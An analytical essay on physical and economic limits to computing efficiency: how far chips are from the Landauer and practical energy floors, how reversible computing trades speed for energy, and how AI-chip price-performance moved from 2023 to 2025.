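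Real chips gain less speed from shorter numbers than the square rule predicts. Nvidia rates the B200 at about four times as many 4-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, while the rule predicts 16 times as many. The chip's remaining headroom is therefore about 130-fold for 16-bit operations and about 520-fold for 4-bit operations. Developers who can use 4-bit numbers have about two more doublings available than the H100 comparison implies.

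Other assumptions are optimistic. The midpoint for switching energy is about 42 $kT$, and by the error formula above, an H100 with switches at that energy would make several errors a second. An AI model might tolerate some of them, but the chip's control circuits would not.

Voltage matters even more because a wire's energy depends on the square of the voltage. A transistor can't turn off sharply at low voltage, since its current falls at most tenfold for every 60-millivolt drop at room temperature. At 36 millivolts, the lowest voltage at which a gate could work in theory, a transistor would carry only four times as much current when on as when off. Ho and colleagues reject that voltage as impractical. They cite one study of a multiplier that used the least energy at about 0.2 volts and another study that puts the practical minimum at 0.5 volts. The midpoint of their own range is about 0.24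 volts, and raising it to 0.5 volts would multiply the wires' energy by about four.

### Dates for the floor

A 200-fold improvement is 7.6 doublings. Counting from the end of 2023, ordinary chips would reach the limit around 2039 if efficiency doubles every two years and around 2047 if it doubles every three. At the recent pace of 2.7 years, the date is 2044, and one standard deviation in the headroom moves it to 2038 or 2051. These dates assume that efficiency improves at a constant rate until chips reach the limit. Progress would more likely slow as each remaining saving becomes harder to find, so users would notice smaller gains before then.

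Other forecasts give quite different dates, mostly because they concern different limits.

| Forecast | What reaches a limit | Energy at the limit | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE roadmap, 2022 edition | Planned reductions in the energy of a logic signal, including its wires | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules per signal | Around 2030 |
| Hanson | Energy per gate operation | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules | Around 2035 |
| Ho and colleagues, with the doubling times above | Efficiency of the best possible ordinary chip | 2.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules per 4-bit operation | 2039–2047 |
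| Demaine and colleagues | Energy per erased bit | 2.8 × 10⁻²¹ joules | 2031–2076 |

The IEEE, an association of engineers, publishes a roadmap of what it expects chip makers to achieve. *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS* (Frank and Edwards, 2023) uses the roadmap's data to show that the energy of a typical signal levels off at about 0.2 femtojoules. That is still 70,000 times the Landauer limit. A signal has to charge wires and the inputs of several other gates, which takes 30 to 40 times as much energy as the transistor channels alone.

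On this roadmap, efficiency doubles by 2037, while the computing capacity that could fit on a given area rises 14.6-fold. Using all of it would produce about seven times as much heat. If cooling doesn't improve, designers would have to slow a 3.18-gigahertz processor to 440 megahertz, and each square millimetre would do only twice as much work as before.

Frank and Edwards (2025) write in *Industry perspective* that the public roadmaps still "paint a dire picture of diminishing returns". Both work on reversible computing, so they have a professional interest in the limits of conventional computing, but the IEEE's *Beyond CMOS* (2023) similarly describes the conventional technologies as "saturating".

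The roadmap and the estimate by Ho and colleagues are hard to reconcile. At the limit that Ho and colleagues calculate, a complete 4-bit operation uses about as much energy as the roadmap allows for one signal, although the operation needs at least 30 switches. If signals stay at 0.2 femtojoules, even a design with only 30 signals per operation would be about seven times as efficient as the H100, not 200 times. This is a rough comparison, because signals inside a compact multiplier travel less far than typical ones. Even so, most of the possible 200-fold gain depends on shorter wires and lower voltages than the industry plans to achieve by 2037. Larger savings than the roadmap projects may be physically possible. Frank and Edwards estimate that thermal noise becomes a problem at about one-eighth of present energies, and Sandia News says that very low voltages might reduce the energy of transistor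 gates 50-fold.

Hanson's date of 2035 now looks too early for reaching the Landauer limit. A five-attojoule transistor gate uses about 1,700 times that limit, so gate energy would have to halve about every 15 months from 2022 to reach it by 2035. At the actual pace of one halving every 3.3 years, gates would reach it around 2057. But ordinary gates become unreliable well above the Landauer limit, at about 100 $kT$. They would reach that level around 2034 at the same pace, so Hanson's date fits the reliability limit much better.

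Frank's 2004 forecasts show how such dates slip. He thought leakage might stop improvement at about five attojoules in four to eight years, and that gates would reach 100 $kT$ in eight to 15 years and the Landauer limit in 15 to 30. Gates took nearly 20 years to reach five attojoules. The forecast was wrong mainly because gate energy fell more slowly than he extrapolated, so chips are further from the floor than he expected.

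The wide range from Demaine and colleagues comes from uncertainty about how many bits a computation erases. They started with a four-processor Intel server that did 7.4 × 10¹⁵ computations per kilowatt-hour. They estimate that its successors will reach the limit in under 18 years if every transistor erases a bit, or in 59 years if a 64-bit computation erases only the 64 bits it overwrites. Recalculating from their published inputs gives about 8 and 49 years, and the 8 rises to 19 if each transistor erases at most one bit per clock cycle. These figures all assume that efficiency still doubles every 1.57 years. If it doubles every 2.7 years instead, 19 and 49 years become 33 and 85, and the range runs from about 2049 to 2101.

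### When electricity becomes the main cost

A limit on efficiency affects the price of computing only to the extent that users pay for energy. Ho and colleagues calculated the energy cost of an H100, which sold for about $30,000 in August 2023. Running at 700 watts for five years, it uses about 30,700 kilowatt-hours. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs about $3,000, or a tenth of the purchase price. A newer chip, the B200, running at 1,000 watts would use $4,380 of electricity in five years, or 11 percent of a $40,000 purchase price.

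Electricity's share of computing costs rises if hardware gets cheaper faster than it gets more efficient. Suppose the hardware cost of an operation halves every two years, close to the trend Gundlach and colleagues assumed, while its energy use halves every 2.7 years. Electricity would then cost about 65 percent as much as hardware by 2044. If efficiency stopped improving then, the two costs would be equal around 2046. If efficiency stopped improving in 2030, as the roadmap suggests for logic signals, they would be equal around 2035.

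Energy could start to matter sooner than this. The price of a chip includes the seller's profit, and Ho and colleagues note that electricity already costs nearly as much as making another chip. Stronger competition could therefore raise electricity's share of the cost without a change in technology. Operators also pay for cooling and power supplies, which cost more for chips that draw more power.

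Even if hardware were free, users would still have to pay for electricity. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, a chip at the energy-efficiency limit estimated by Ho and colleagues would carry out about 10²² 16-bit operations per dollar of electricity. That is about 2,200 times as many as an H100 provides per dollar when its price is included.

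## Reversible computing and the split between speed and energy

A reversible computer can dissipate less energy per operation than the Landauer limit because it erases almost no information. Avoiding erasure takes extra steps and memory, and gradual switching takes time. A simple model shows when the loss of speed would cause the slowdown Hanson expected, and how large that slowdown would be.

### A gate that runs both ways

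The controlled swap, or Fredkin gate, has three input bits and three output bits. It swaps the second and third bits if the first is 1, and changes nothing if the first is 0. Running the gate twice restores the original bits, so it is its own inverse. *Gigahertz Sub-Landauer Momentum Computing* (Ray and Crutchfield, 2022) points out that the gate is also universal, meaning that engineers could build any digital computation from it.

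With a third input of 0, the gate calculates AND.

| First input | Second input | Third input | First output | Second output | Third output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The last column is the output of an ordinary AND gate. The other two outputs make every row different, so the three outputs together identify the inputs.

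The drawback is that each AND uses up one blank bit and can leave behind two bits that the rest of the program doesn't need. A long program would fill its memory with these leftover bits, and resetting them to 0 would erase information after all.

The same gate can copy a bit. If the second and third inputs are 1 and 0, the third output equals the first input. Li and Vitányi explain in *Reversibility and Adiabatic Computation* that a program can also reverse this, using one copy of a record to clear the other, provided the two are known to be identical. Neither copying nor clearing in this way requires a minimum amount of energy.

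### Bennett's method

In 1973 Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, showed how a reversible program can clear its intermediate results. The program saves every intermediate result until it has the answer, copies the answer into blank memory, and then runs backwards until only the input and the copied answer remain. Vitányi (2005), in *Time, Space, and Energy in Reversible Computing*, notes that Lecerf had published a reversible simulation ten years before Bennett, but that it drew little attention.

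Running forwards and then backwards takes about twice as long as the original computation. Memory is a bigger problem, because the memory needed grows with the number of steps. A program that runs for an hour at a billion steps a second takes 3.6 trillion steps, so saving even one bit per step would fill 450 gigabytes.

Bennett's 1989 method saves memory by repeating some of the work. It divides the computation into segments and stores a checkpoint, a complete copy of the program's working memory, at the end of some of them. The program can create or clear a checkpoint only if it still has the previous one, because it must recalculate the segment between them.

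Suppose there are four segments but only enough room for three checkpoints besides the input. The program can proceed as follows:

1. Create checkpoints 1 and 2, then clear 1.
2. Create checkpoints 3 and 4, then clear 3.
3. Create checkpoint 1 again, use it to clear 2, then clear 1.

Only checkpoint 4, the final result, remains. The program has run nine segments to do the work of four. With room for four checkpoints, it would need only seven runs, because it could create all four in order and then clear the first three in reverse order.

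Bennett applied the same idea at several levels, treating each group of segments as one segment of a longer computation. With $n$ levels and groups of $k$, the method handles $k^n$ segments in $(2k-1)^n$ runs and uses $n(k-1)+1$ checkpoints. The table applies these formulas to a computation of about a million segments.

| Group size, $k$ | Levels, $n$ | Checkpoints | Work compared with the original |
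|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 21 | 3,325 times |
| 10 | 6 | 55 | 47 times |
| 100 | 3 | 298 | 7.9 times |
| 1,000 | 2 | 1,999 | 4.0 times |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 2.0 times |

Each additional level multiplies the work by $2 - 1/k$, or nearly two when the groups are large.

If the original computation takes $T$ steps and $S$ units of memory, Bennett's theorem, with corrections by Levine and Sherman, gives a reversible version for any positive number $\varepsilon$. Its running time and memory are proportional to

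$$\frac{T^{1+\varepsilon}}{S^{\varepsilon}} \quad\text{and}\quad \varepsilon\, 2^{1/\varepsilon}\, S\left(1 + \log\frac{T}{S}\right).$$

Memory therefore grows only with the logarithm of the running time for a fixed $\varepsilon$. Time grows slightly faster than in the original. A smaller $\varepsilon$ brings the growth in time closer to the original's, but the factor $\varepsilon 2^{1/\varepsilon}$ rises very quickly, from about 100 when $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 to about 10²⁸ when $\varepsilon$ is 0.01.

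Some schedules are faster than Bennett's. Knill (1995), in *An Analysis of Bennett's Pebble Game*, calculated the smallest possible number of runs for a given number of checkpoints. A computation of 64 segments needs at least seven checkpoints. With seven, the minimum is 531 runs, while Bennett's schedule takes 729. The minimum falls to 231 with 12 checkpoints and 127 with 64.

Yokoyama (2026), in *The Exact Growth Rate of Space-Optimal Reversible Pebbling on Chains*, found that for long computations with the fewest possible checkpoints, the minimum number of runs grows as the number of segments to the power 1.33, compared with 1.585 for Bennett's schedule. For the million segments in the first row of the table, Yokoyama's results and Knill's figures together imply that the best schedule does between about 100 and 1,300 times the original work, compared with 3,325 times for Bennett's.

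### Hanson's stronger version

Hanson described Bennett's result more favourably, writing on Overcoming Bias that a reversible version of a computation "takes exactly the same time" as the original. In his account, it needs only a logarithmic amount of extra memory and parallel processors, which clear the intermediate results in the background.

Bennett's theorem does not establish Hanson's version. If a logarithmic number of processors could finish in the original time $T$, one processor could do all their work in turn in time proportional to $T \log T$, using only logarithmically more memory than the original program. That would have settled whether a reversible simulation can have almost linear time and almost linear memory at once, but Vitányi's survey, written 16 years after Bennett's paper, lists this as its main open problem.

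There is also evidence against a general solution. *Relativized Separation of Reversible and Irreversible Space-Time Complexity Classes* (Frank and Ammer, 2017) considers a program that repeatedly applies a function it can't easily invert, such as a cryptographic hash. To recover an earlier value, the program has to go back to a checkpoint and calculate forwards again. Frank and Ammer proved that reversible programs need more resources than ordinary ones when they can query the function but can't see how it works. They acknowledge that such proofs don't automatically carry over to real functions, whose inner workings a program might exploit.

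Many programs should do better than the general method. Frank and Ammer report that many specific computations have reversible versions with no greater combined use of time and memory. For example, adding one whole number to another needs no checkpoint because subtraction undoes it. Rounding the result would lose information, so a programmer might have to save the discarded digits.

Programs can also be mostly reversible. Li and Vitányi showed that a limited amount of erasing can reduce the memory requirement. Suppose a program completes 100 segments with Bennett's method, using two levels and groups of ten, then erases the checkpoint it started from and repeats the process from the new one. It does 3.6 times the original work and never needs more than 20 checkpoints, however long it runs. If an ordinary program erases about one checkpoint's worth of data in each segment, this one erases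 a hundredth as much.

That compromise may be enough in practice, because real circuits lose energy in other ways, which limits the benefit of eliminating the last few erasures. Programmers might not have to write the reversible code themselves. Vitányi considers writing it by hand unnatural and difficult, and proposes compilers that convert ordinary programs. Compiler writers and processor designers could then do most of the adapting that Hanson expected, although users' programs would still need the extra computation and memory.

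### Why gradual switching saves energy

Reversible logic removes the need to lose energy, but a circuit that uses it can still lose energy. A bit on a chip is usually a voltage on a wire. An ordinary gate suddenly connects the wire to a supply at the full voltage $V$, so charging and discharging the wire's capacitance $C$ turns $CV^2$ of energy into heat.

Adiabatic switching means raising the supply voltage gradually, so that the wire's voltage is never far behind. If the change takes time $T$, the current is $CV/T$. A current $I$ through a resistance $R$ produces heat at a rate of $I^2R$, so the energy lost is

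$$\left(\frac{CV}{T}\right)^2 R \times T = \frac{RC}{T}\,CV^2.$$

This holds when $T$ is much longer than $RC$, the wire's natural charging time. Gradually lowering the voltage loses the same amount again. If each change takes $20RC$, charging and discharging the wire together lose about a tenth of $CV^2$.

A reversible gate running at half speed loses half as much energy per operation. It also performs half as many operations per second, so it uses a quarter of the power. Four such gates can therefore run on the original power, and together they perform twice as many operations per second as one gate at full speed.

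For a chip limited by heat, this already gives the square-root relationship behind Hanson's slowdown. If manufacturers put 100 times as many gates on the chip, each has to run at a tenth of the speed to keep the power constant, so total work rises only tenfold.

The saving depends on reversible logic. A circuit can drain a wire gradually only if the supply starts at the wire's voltage, so the circuit needs a record of whether the wire holds a 1 or a 0. The gate's inputs or another copy of the bit can serve as that record. Without one, the circuit has to connect the wire to a fixed voltage, and any difference between the two voltages produces heat.

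The power supply also has to recover energy and reuse it. A resonator can do this because energy moves back and forth in it, as in a swinging pendulum. Frank and Ammer describe a resonator's quality factor as the energy it transfers in a cycle divided by the energy it loses. With a quality factor of 20, the resonator loses a twentieth of the energy it transfers each cycle, even if the gates lose nothing.

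### The cost model

Slower gates save electricity but take longer to do the same work, so users have to own more of them. Suppose a gate costs $p$ per second to own, including its share of the chip's purchase price. One operation takes time $T$ and uses energy $c/T$, where $c$ is a constant that depends on the circuit, and energy costs $e$ per unit. The cost of an operation is

$$K = pT + \frac{ec}{T}.$$

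Longer operations raise the first term and lower the second. Setting the derivative with respect to $T$ to zero gives the cheapest operating time and the cost at that time:

$$T^* = \sqrt{\frac{ec}{p}}, \qquad K^* = 2\sqrt{pec}.$$

At this point, users spend the same amount on hardware and energy. If hardware becomes 100 times cheaper while $e$ and $c$ stay the same, the best operating time becomes ten times longer and an operation becomes only ten times cheaper. On a logarithmic scale, half of the improvement goes to running the gates more slowly, which is the split Hanson described.

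Operations per dollar grow at the average of the rates at which $p$ and $ec$ fall. The table assumes that the cost of owning a gate halves every two years and the price of energy is constant.

| Rate at which $c$ falls | Growth rate per year | Doubling time | Slowdown factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.17 | 4 years | 2 |
| Half as fast as $p$ | 0.26 | 2.7 years | 1.33 |
| As fast as $p$ | 0.35 | 2 years | 1 |

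Reversible computing therefore does not always cause the halving in the first row. The halving disappears if engineers reduce the energy constant as fast as they reduce the cost of hardware.

How fast $c$ falls depends on why gates get cheaper. For the circuit above, $c$ is proportional to $RC^2V^2$. If manufacturers halve every dimension of a wire, its capacitance halves. Its resistance doubles, because the wire is half as long but has a quarter of the cross-section. At constant voltage, $c$ therefore halves. Four times as many gates fit on the same area, so $p$ falls to a quarter if the cost per area is constant. This corresponds to the middle row, with a slowdown factor of 1.33.

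Cheaper manufacturing would lower $p$ without changing $c$, as in the first row. Manufacturers already struggle to shrink transistors further, so cheaper manufacturing may be the more common source of improvement by the time reversible computing becomes useful. In that case, a slowdown factor close to two is a reasonable estimate, and it matches the weight Hanson seems to have given this step.

Once ordinary chips reach their energy limit and electricity dominates the cost, growth would nearly stop. Reversible computing, with growth at half the old rate, would be a large improvement.

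### When running slowly pays

Gates have a minimum switching time, and the model's optimum applies only if $T^*$ is longer than that minimum. This happens exactly when electricity costs more than hardware with the gates running at full speed. Electricity adds only about a tenth to the price of an H100, so hardware would have to become about ten times cheaper, while energy costs stayed the same, before running the gates more slowly saved money.

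Frank and Ammer define the power premium as the lifetime cost of power and cooling divided by the cost of the hardware. They argue that reducing energy use by a factor $F$ requires at least $F$ times as many devices for the same performance. Reducing energy use by a factor larger than the power premium therefore can't save money, because the extra hardware would cost more than the power and cooling it saved.

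The cost model makes this bound more exact. Suppose that at full speed the hardware costs 1 and the power costs $P$. Running $F$ times slower changes the total from $1 + P$ to $F + P/F$. At $F = P$ the totals are equal, so users save nothing by slowing down that much. The total is lowest at $F = \sqrt{P}$.

| Power premium, $P$ | Best reduction in speed | Total cost before | Total cost after | Gain |
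|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | None | 1.1 | 1.1 | None |
| 4 | 2-fold | 5 | 4 | 1.25-fold |
| 100 | 10-fold | 101 | 20 | 5-fold |
| 10,000 | 100-fold | 10,001 | 200 | 50-fold |

This is still too favourable, because it leaves out the extra operations that reversible programs perform. Bennett's simplest method doubles the number of operations, which doubles the cost to $2(F + P/F)$, or $4\sqrt{P}$ at the best speed. That is lower than the original $1 + P$ only if $P$ is above about 14. With 3.6 times as many operations, as in the example with occasional erasing, $P$ has to be above about 50. These thresholds don't include the cost of memory for the checkpoints.

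General-purpose reversible computing might therefore become worthwhile only long after electricity starts to cost more than hardware. If hardware costs halve every two years and the energy cost of ordinary computing stays constant, the power premium takes nearly eight years to rise from 1 to 14 and more than eleven to reach 50. Programs that need little extra work could switch much earlier.

Slower gates also make it harder to use the additional hardware. In the example where hardware becomes 100 times cheaper, the same budget buys 100 times as many gates, each running at a tenth of the speed. To do ten times as much work in the same time, a user has to divide it among all of these gates, and any part of the program that must run in sequence takes ten times longer. If users run many independent copies of an emulation or AI model, the cost could still fall tenfold, but each copy might run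 more slowly.

The cost model may also understate the benefits of reversible computing because it treats energy only as an expense, when heat also limits how closely engineers can pack circuits. Frank and Ammer cite results showing that, for many parallel computations whose processors communicate often, lower heat output eventually gives better performance even if energy costs nothing. Designers can place cooler devices closer together, so signals travel shorter distances.

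### Leakage and the long run

In the model, a gate can save as much energy as its owner wants by running slowly enough. But transistors also leak current, so a slower operation loses more energy to leakage. Let $\tau_s$ be the time that determines the switching loss, and $\tau_\ell$ the time in which leakage would lose an amount of energy equal to $CV^2$. The energy lost in one operation is then

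$$E = CV^2\left(\frac{\tau_s}{T} + \frac{T}{\tau_\ell}\right).$$

It is lowest when $T = \sqrt{\tau_s\tau_\ell}$, where it equals $2CV^2\sqrt{\tau_s/\tau_\ell}$. Running any more slowly increases the loss.

To reduce the minimum energy by a factor of $N$, engineers therefore have to increase the ratio $\tau_\ell/\tau_s$ by $N^2$. If leakage takes 400 times as long as switching, the lowest possible loss is a tenth of $CV^2$. Reducing the loss to a hundredth of $CV^2$ requires a ratio of 40,000. Engineers can't improve the two times independently, because many changes that make a transistor leak less also make it conduct less well when it is on.

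Leakage also affects the economics. If a gate leaks power $\ell$, the cost of an operation becomes

$$K = (p + e\ell)T + \frac{ec}{T}.$$

Leakage in effect adds $e\ell$ to $p$, the price of owning the gate. The square-root rule still holds as long as $p$ is much larger than $e\ell$. Once leakage costs more than the gate itself, making the hardware cheaper does little to lower the cost of an operation. Even if gates are free, each operation costs at least $2e\sqrt{\ell c}$. For growth to continue at half the old rate, engineers would have to reduce leakage along with the cost of hardware.

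Frank is more optimistic about the long run. In *Quantum Foundations of Classical Reversible Computing*, Frank and Shukla (2021) argue that reversible computing could allow the efficiency of digital technology "to continue improving indefinitely". They consider it the only approach to general digital computing that could get around the limits set by thermal energy. Frank and Ammer knew of no fundamental reason that better engineering couldn't keep reducing leakage and power-supply losses.

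These claims are compatible with a lasting slowdown because they concern energy per operation. That energy could keep falling for centuries while users put half of each hardware improvement toward running the hardware more slowly. Frank and Shukla's paper sets out a research plan for finding the minimum energy a reversible device must lose at a given speed, which they don't claim to know.

### Reversible gates that work quickly

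Not every kind of device has to lose energy in proportion to its speed. Ray and Crutchfield designed a superconducting circuit that swaps the values 0 and 1 in a few nanoseconds. In their simulations, the swap used less energy than the Landauer limit at the circuit's temperature.

The circuit behaves like a ball in a landscape with two valleys, where the left valley represents 0 and the right one represents 1. The controller briefly replaces the two valleys with a single bowl, and the ball rolls to the opposite side. The controller then restores the valleys. Changing the landscape gives the ball energy at the start, but the controller recovers most of it at the end.

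The swap works because it is fast. While the ball moves, its momentum carries the information about where it started, and collisions with the surroundings would gradually destroy that information. A slower swap would allow more of these collisions and so lose more energy. If engineers could build whole computers this way, the cost model's trade-off between speed and energy would not apply.

That is still a long way off. Ray and Crutchfield's group has used the same kind of device in experiments on erasing bits, but the low-energy swap is one operation, and it was simulated. Connecting three of these devices could produce a Fredkin gate. A computer would need very large numbers of them, along with control signals that also use little energy.

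The circuit also works at around 1 kelvin. Even a perfect refrigerator needs about 300 joules of work to move one joule of heat from that temperature to room temperature, and real refrigerators need much more. The simulated device loses so little energy that it might still save some overall, if the cooling system and controls don't use more than it saves.

### Vaire's test chip

Vaire Computing, a start-up that designs reversible chips, uses ordinary silicon transistors. In 2025 it reported that a test chip made with a 22-nanometre process and running at 500 megahertz had an energy recovery factor of 1.77 for an array of capacitors and 1.41 for an adder circuit.

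If the factor is an ordinary circuit's energy loss divided by the test circuit's, the array lost 44 percent less energy than an ordinary circuit would, and the adder lost 29 percent less. The adder's result is more relevant because the adder calculates, while the capacitor array only stores and returns charge. Neither figure shows how much energy a complete processor would save, because a processor must also move data and control its circuits.

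An energy saving of 29 percent would have little commercial value for AI chips at present. If electricity costs a tenth as much as the hardware, the saving lowers the total cost by less than 3 percent, and a reversible circuit that needed 3 percent more hardware would cancel it. Battery-powered devices could benefit sooner, because their users value energy well above the grid price.

The large gains in the cost model would require a much higher recovery factor. At a power premium of 100, the best design uses a tenth as much energy per operation as one running at full speed. If leakage were the main limit on the adder, raising its recovery factor from 1.41 to 10 would require a 50-fold increase in the ratio of leakage time to switching time.

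## Specialised chips and the price of AI computing since 2023

Hanson's three steps leave out specialised chips, which do fewer kinds of work than an ordinary processor but do them more cheaply. Nvidia's AI chips descend from the graphics processing unit (GPU), which originally drew images for computer games. Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and Amazon's Trainium chips are more specialised still, built for the arithmetic of AI models. This arithmetic is easy to divide among processors, so designers can fill a chip with identical circuits that perform it.

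### Where the savings come from

A programmable processor uses most of the energy for a simple calculation to fetch and decode the instruction and find the numbers it needs. Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, has put this overhead at about 30 picojoules per instruction on a GPU, compared with 1.5 picojoules for one 16-bit multiplication and addition. The arithmetic therefore accounts for less than 5 percent of the total.

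A matrix unit spreads the overhead of each instruction over many calculations. A single instruction can multiply two 4-by-4 matrices, which takes 64 multiply-add calculations. On Dally's figures, these use about 110 picojoules, and the overhead brings the total to 140, or 2.2 picojoules per calculation instead of 31.5.

The unit also reads fewer numbers. Sixty-four separate multiplications need 128 inputs, but the two matrices contain only 32 numbers, and the unit uses each of them four times. Google's first TPU reused numbers much more, passing them directly between neighbouring multipliers in a grid of 65,536. Such a chip can also omit most of the circuits that ordinary processors use to predict branches and reorder instructions, which leaves more area for multipliers.

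Shorter number formats also save chip area. A multiplier combines every digit of one number with every digit of the other, so its size grows roughly with the square of the number of digits. The standard 32-bit format for fractional numbers has 24 significant binary digits and uses other bits for the sign and scale. bfloat16, a 16-bit format popular in AI, has only eight, so its multiplier combines 64 pairs of digits instead of 576. However, the shorter format only halves the memory and energy needed to store and move each number, and chips spend much of their energy moving data.

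Calculations with 4-bit numbers are less accurate because each number can take only 16 values. Nvidia's 4-bit format gives each group of 16 numbers a shared 8-bit scale factor, which raises the average storage to 4.5 bits per number. AI models can often tolerate such coarse rounding because each result is a sum of many products, and the errors partly cancel. A simulation that feeds its results back into itself for thousands of steps may tolerate it less well.

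### Splitting a thousandfold gain

At the Hot Chips conference in 2023, Dally claimed that a single Nvidia chip could run AI models a thousand times faster than one from ten years earlier. He divided the gain into four factors.

| Source | Factor | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16 | 40% |
| Instructions that do more work, including matrix instructions | 12.5 | 37% |
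| Better manufacturing | 2.5 | 13% |
| Skipping zeros in the model (sparsity) | 2 | 10% |

The split probably understates manufacturing's contribution. The H100 has 80 billion transistors, while the 2012 chip it is compared with has 7.1 billion, and designers could not have added so many multipliers without the extra transistors. The factor of 16 for number formats is the square of the fourfold reduction from 32 bits to 8, but on Nvidia's recent chips, halving the length of the numbers usually only doubles the rated speed. The sparsity factor applies only to models in which developers have set half of the parameters to zero in a regular pattern.

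The newer chip is a thousand times as fast but uses about three times as much power, so its energy efficiency is about 340 times as high.

A user who needs a fixed number format gains much less. Rahman (2024), in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, found that 16-bit performance grew by 36 percent a year, with additional gains from matrix units and number formats designed for AI. At that rate, performance would grow about 22-fold in ten years. Neither figure is adjusted for price, and AI chips have become much more expensive.

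### Epoch's price-performance series

In a 2026 study, Epoch AI estimated how much performance buyers of AI chips got for their money in each quarter from 2023 to 2025. The study covers 24 chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon. For each quarter, Epoch divided the combined performance of all the chips sold by their combined price in constant 2025 dollars:

$$\frac{\sum_i \text{performance}_i \times \text{units}_i}{\sum_i \text{price}_i \times \text{units}_i}.$$

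Performance means peak bit-operations per second, as in Gray's series. Each chip counts in proportion to what buyers spent on it, so an excellent chip that hardly anyone bought has little effect.

The average rose from 5.6 × 10¹¹ to 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second per dollar. Epoch's fitted trend is 49 percent a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36 to 66 percent. This is equivalent to a continuous growth rate of 0.40 a year and a doubling time of 1.7 years, slightly shorter than the traditional two years of Moore's law. Epoch's earlier estimate was 37 percent a year, or a doubling every 2.2 years, which is just inside the new interval.

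The result depends heavily on the period measured. The second and last rows below are based on Epoch's quarterly data, and the others are Epoch's own figures.

| Window | Yearly growth |
|---|---|
| All twelve quarters, fitted trend | 49% |
| First quarter compared with last | 40% |
| 2023 to mid-2024 | 6% |
| Mid-2024 to the end of 2025 | Roughly 100% |
| Last two quarters of 2025 | About 10% |

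Growth came in a spurt because buyers switched to Blackwell, a new generation of Nvidia chips. Blackwell's share of spending rose from zero in the third quarter of 2024 to 79 percent at the end of 2025. Before the switch, most of the money went to the H100, whose performance per dollar improved only as its price slowly fell. Once most buyers had switched, growth nearly stopped again.

The three years of data thus include only one change of generation, which makes the trend less certain than twelve data points suggest. The gains also vary widely between generations. In early 2023, the H100 offered only about 27 percent more performance per dollar than its predecessor, the A100. At the end of 2025, the two main Blackwell chips, the GB200 and GB300, offered 76 and 133 percent more than the H100. A longer comparison gives some support to the trend. Epoch estimates that the GB300 is 37 times as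 cost-effective as Nvidia's P100 of 2016, which also works out to 49 percent a year over nine years.

Export rules also affected average performance per dollar. To comply with American restrictions, Nvidia sold Chinese customers the H20, a slowed-down chip with about a third of the H100's performance per dollar. Without the H20, the average for the third quarter of 2024 would have been 8 percent higher. The H20 had disappeared from the data by the end of 2025, and its absence raised the average without any improvement in the chips themselves.

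Epoch uses peak speeds, but two chips with the same peak can run the same job at very different speeds, depending on their software, memory and connections to other chips. The prices cover only the chip and its module, not the rest of the server.

Epoch prices Google's and Amazon's chips at what the companies pay their manufacturing partners, because the companies mostly use the chips themselves or rent them out. Nvidia's prices include its profit. With these prices, Google's TPU v6e provides 5.9 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's H100. But Fortune's *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%* (2026) puts Nvidia's gross margin at 75 percent. If that margin applied to each chip, an H100 priced at its production cost would provide four times as much performance per dollar as an H100 at its current price, and a GB300 priced the same way would provide about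 nine times as much. Most of the TPU's apparent advantage over the H100 could therefore come from Nvidia's profit.

The series ends in 2025 because Epoch's later sales estimates are incomplete. Epoch's dashboard, *Trends in AI* (2026), still gave 49 percent after its update on 5 November 2026.

### What counting bits leaves out

Weighting operations by their bit length is meant to prevent short number formats from inflating the trend. The H100 can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second or 1,979 trillion 8-bit ones. The two ratings are almost identical when multiplied by the number of bits. Someone whose model works just as well with 8-bit numbers gets twice as many useful operations from the same chip, but the weighted measure does not include this gain.

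The correction works only if a chip's speed doubles each time the number of bits is halved, which isn't true of the GB300. According to Nvidia's specifications, it does 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second and 2,500 trillion 16-bit operations, so it is six times as fast at 4-bit work, not four. Epoch's estimate that it has about 200 times the performance of the P100 matches only the 4-bit rating. For 16-bit work, the GB300 is no faster than the GB200 and costs more.

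The gain per dollar between an H100 bought in early 2023 and a GB300 bought in late 2025 therefore depends on the format.

| Numbers used on the H100 and on the GB300 | Operations per dollar |
|---|---|
| 16-bit on both | 1.9 times |
| Weighted by bits, as Epoch does | 2.9 times |
| 8-bit, then 4-bit | 5.8 times |
| 16-bit, then 4-bit | 11.6 times |

Refitting Epoch's quarterly data with the GB300's 16-bit speed lowers the trend from 49 to about 40 percent a year. For developers who could switch to numbers with fewer bits during those years, 49 percent is much too low. Many could do so when running trained models, but rounding causes more problems in training because training depends on adding up very small adjustments.

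### Buying and renting

Many users rent chips by the hour instead of buying them, and from late 2025 rents moved in the opposite direction to Epoch's series. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers of computing each month. *The Great GPU Shortage* (SemiAnalysis, 2026) reports that the price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026.

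Rents had been falling until then. The price history accompanying SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists one-year contracts at $2.70 to $3.40 in the first half of 2023 and $2.20 to $2.50 in the second quarter of 2024. By March 2026, renters were paying about as much for the same chip as they had two years earlier.

SemiAnalysis attributes the price rise to rapidly growing demand, especially for AI agents that write software, and to delays in adding new machines. Most observers had expected prices to fall because Blackwell chips could do the same work more cheaply. Before electricity and other costs, a chip bought for $26,000 takes about 21 months of constant use to earn back its price at $1.70 an hour, and about 15 months at $2.35.

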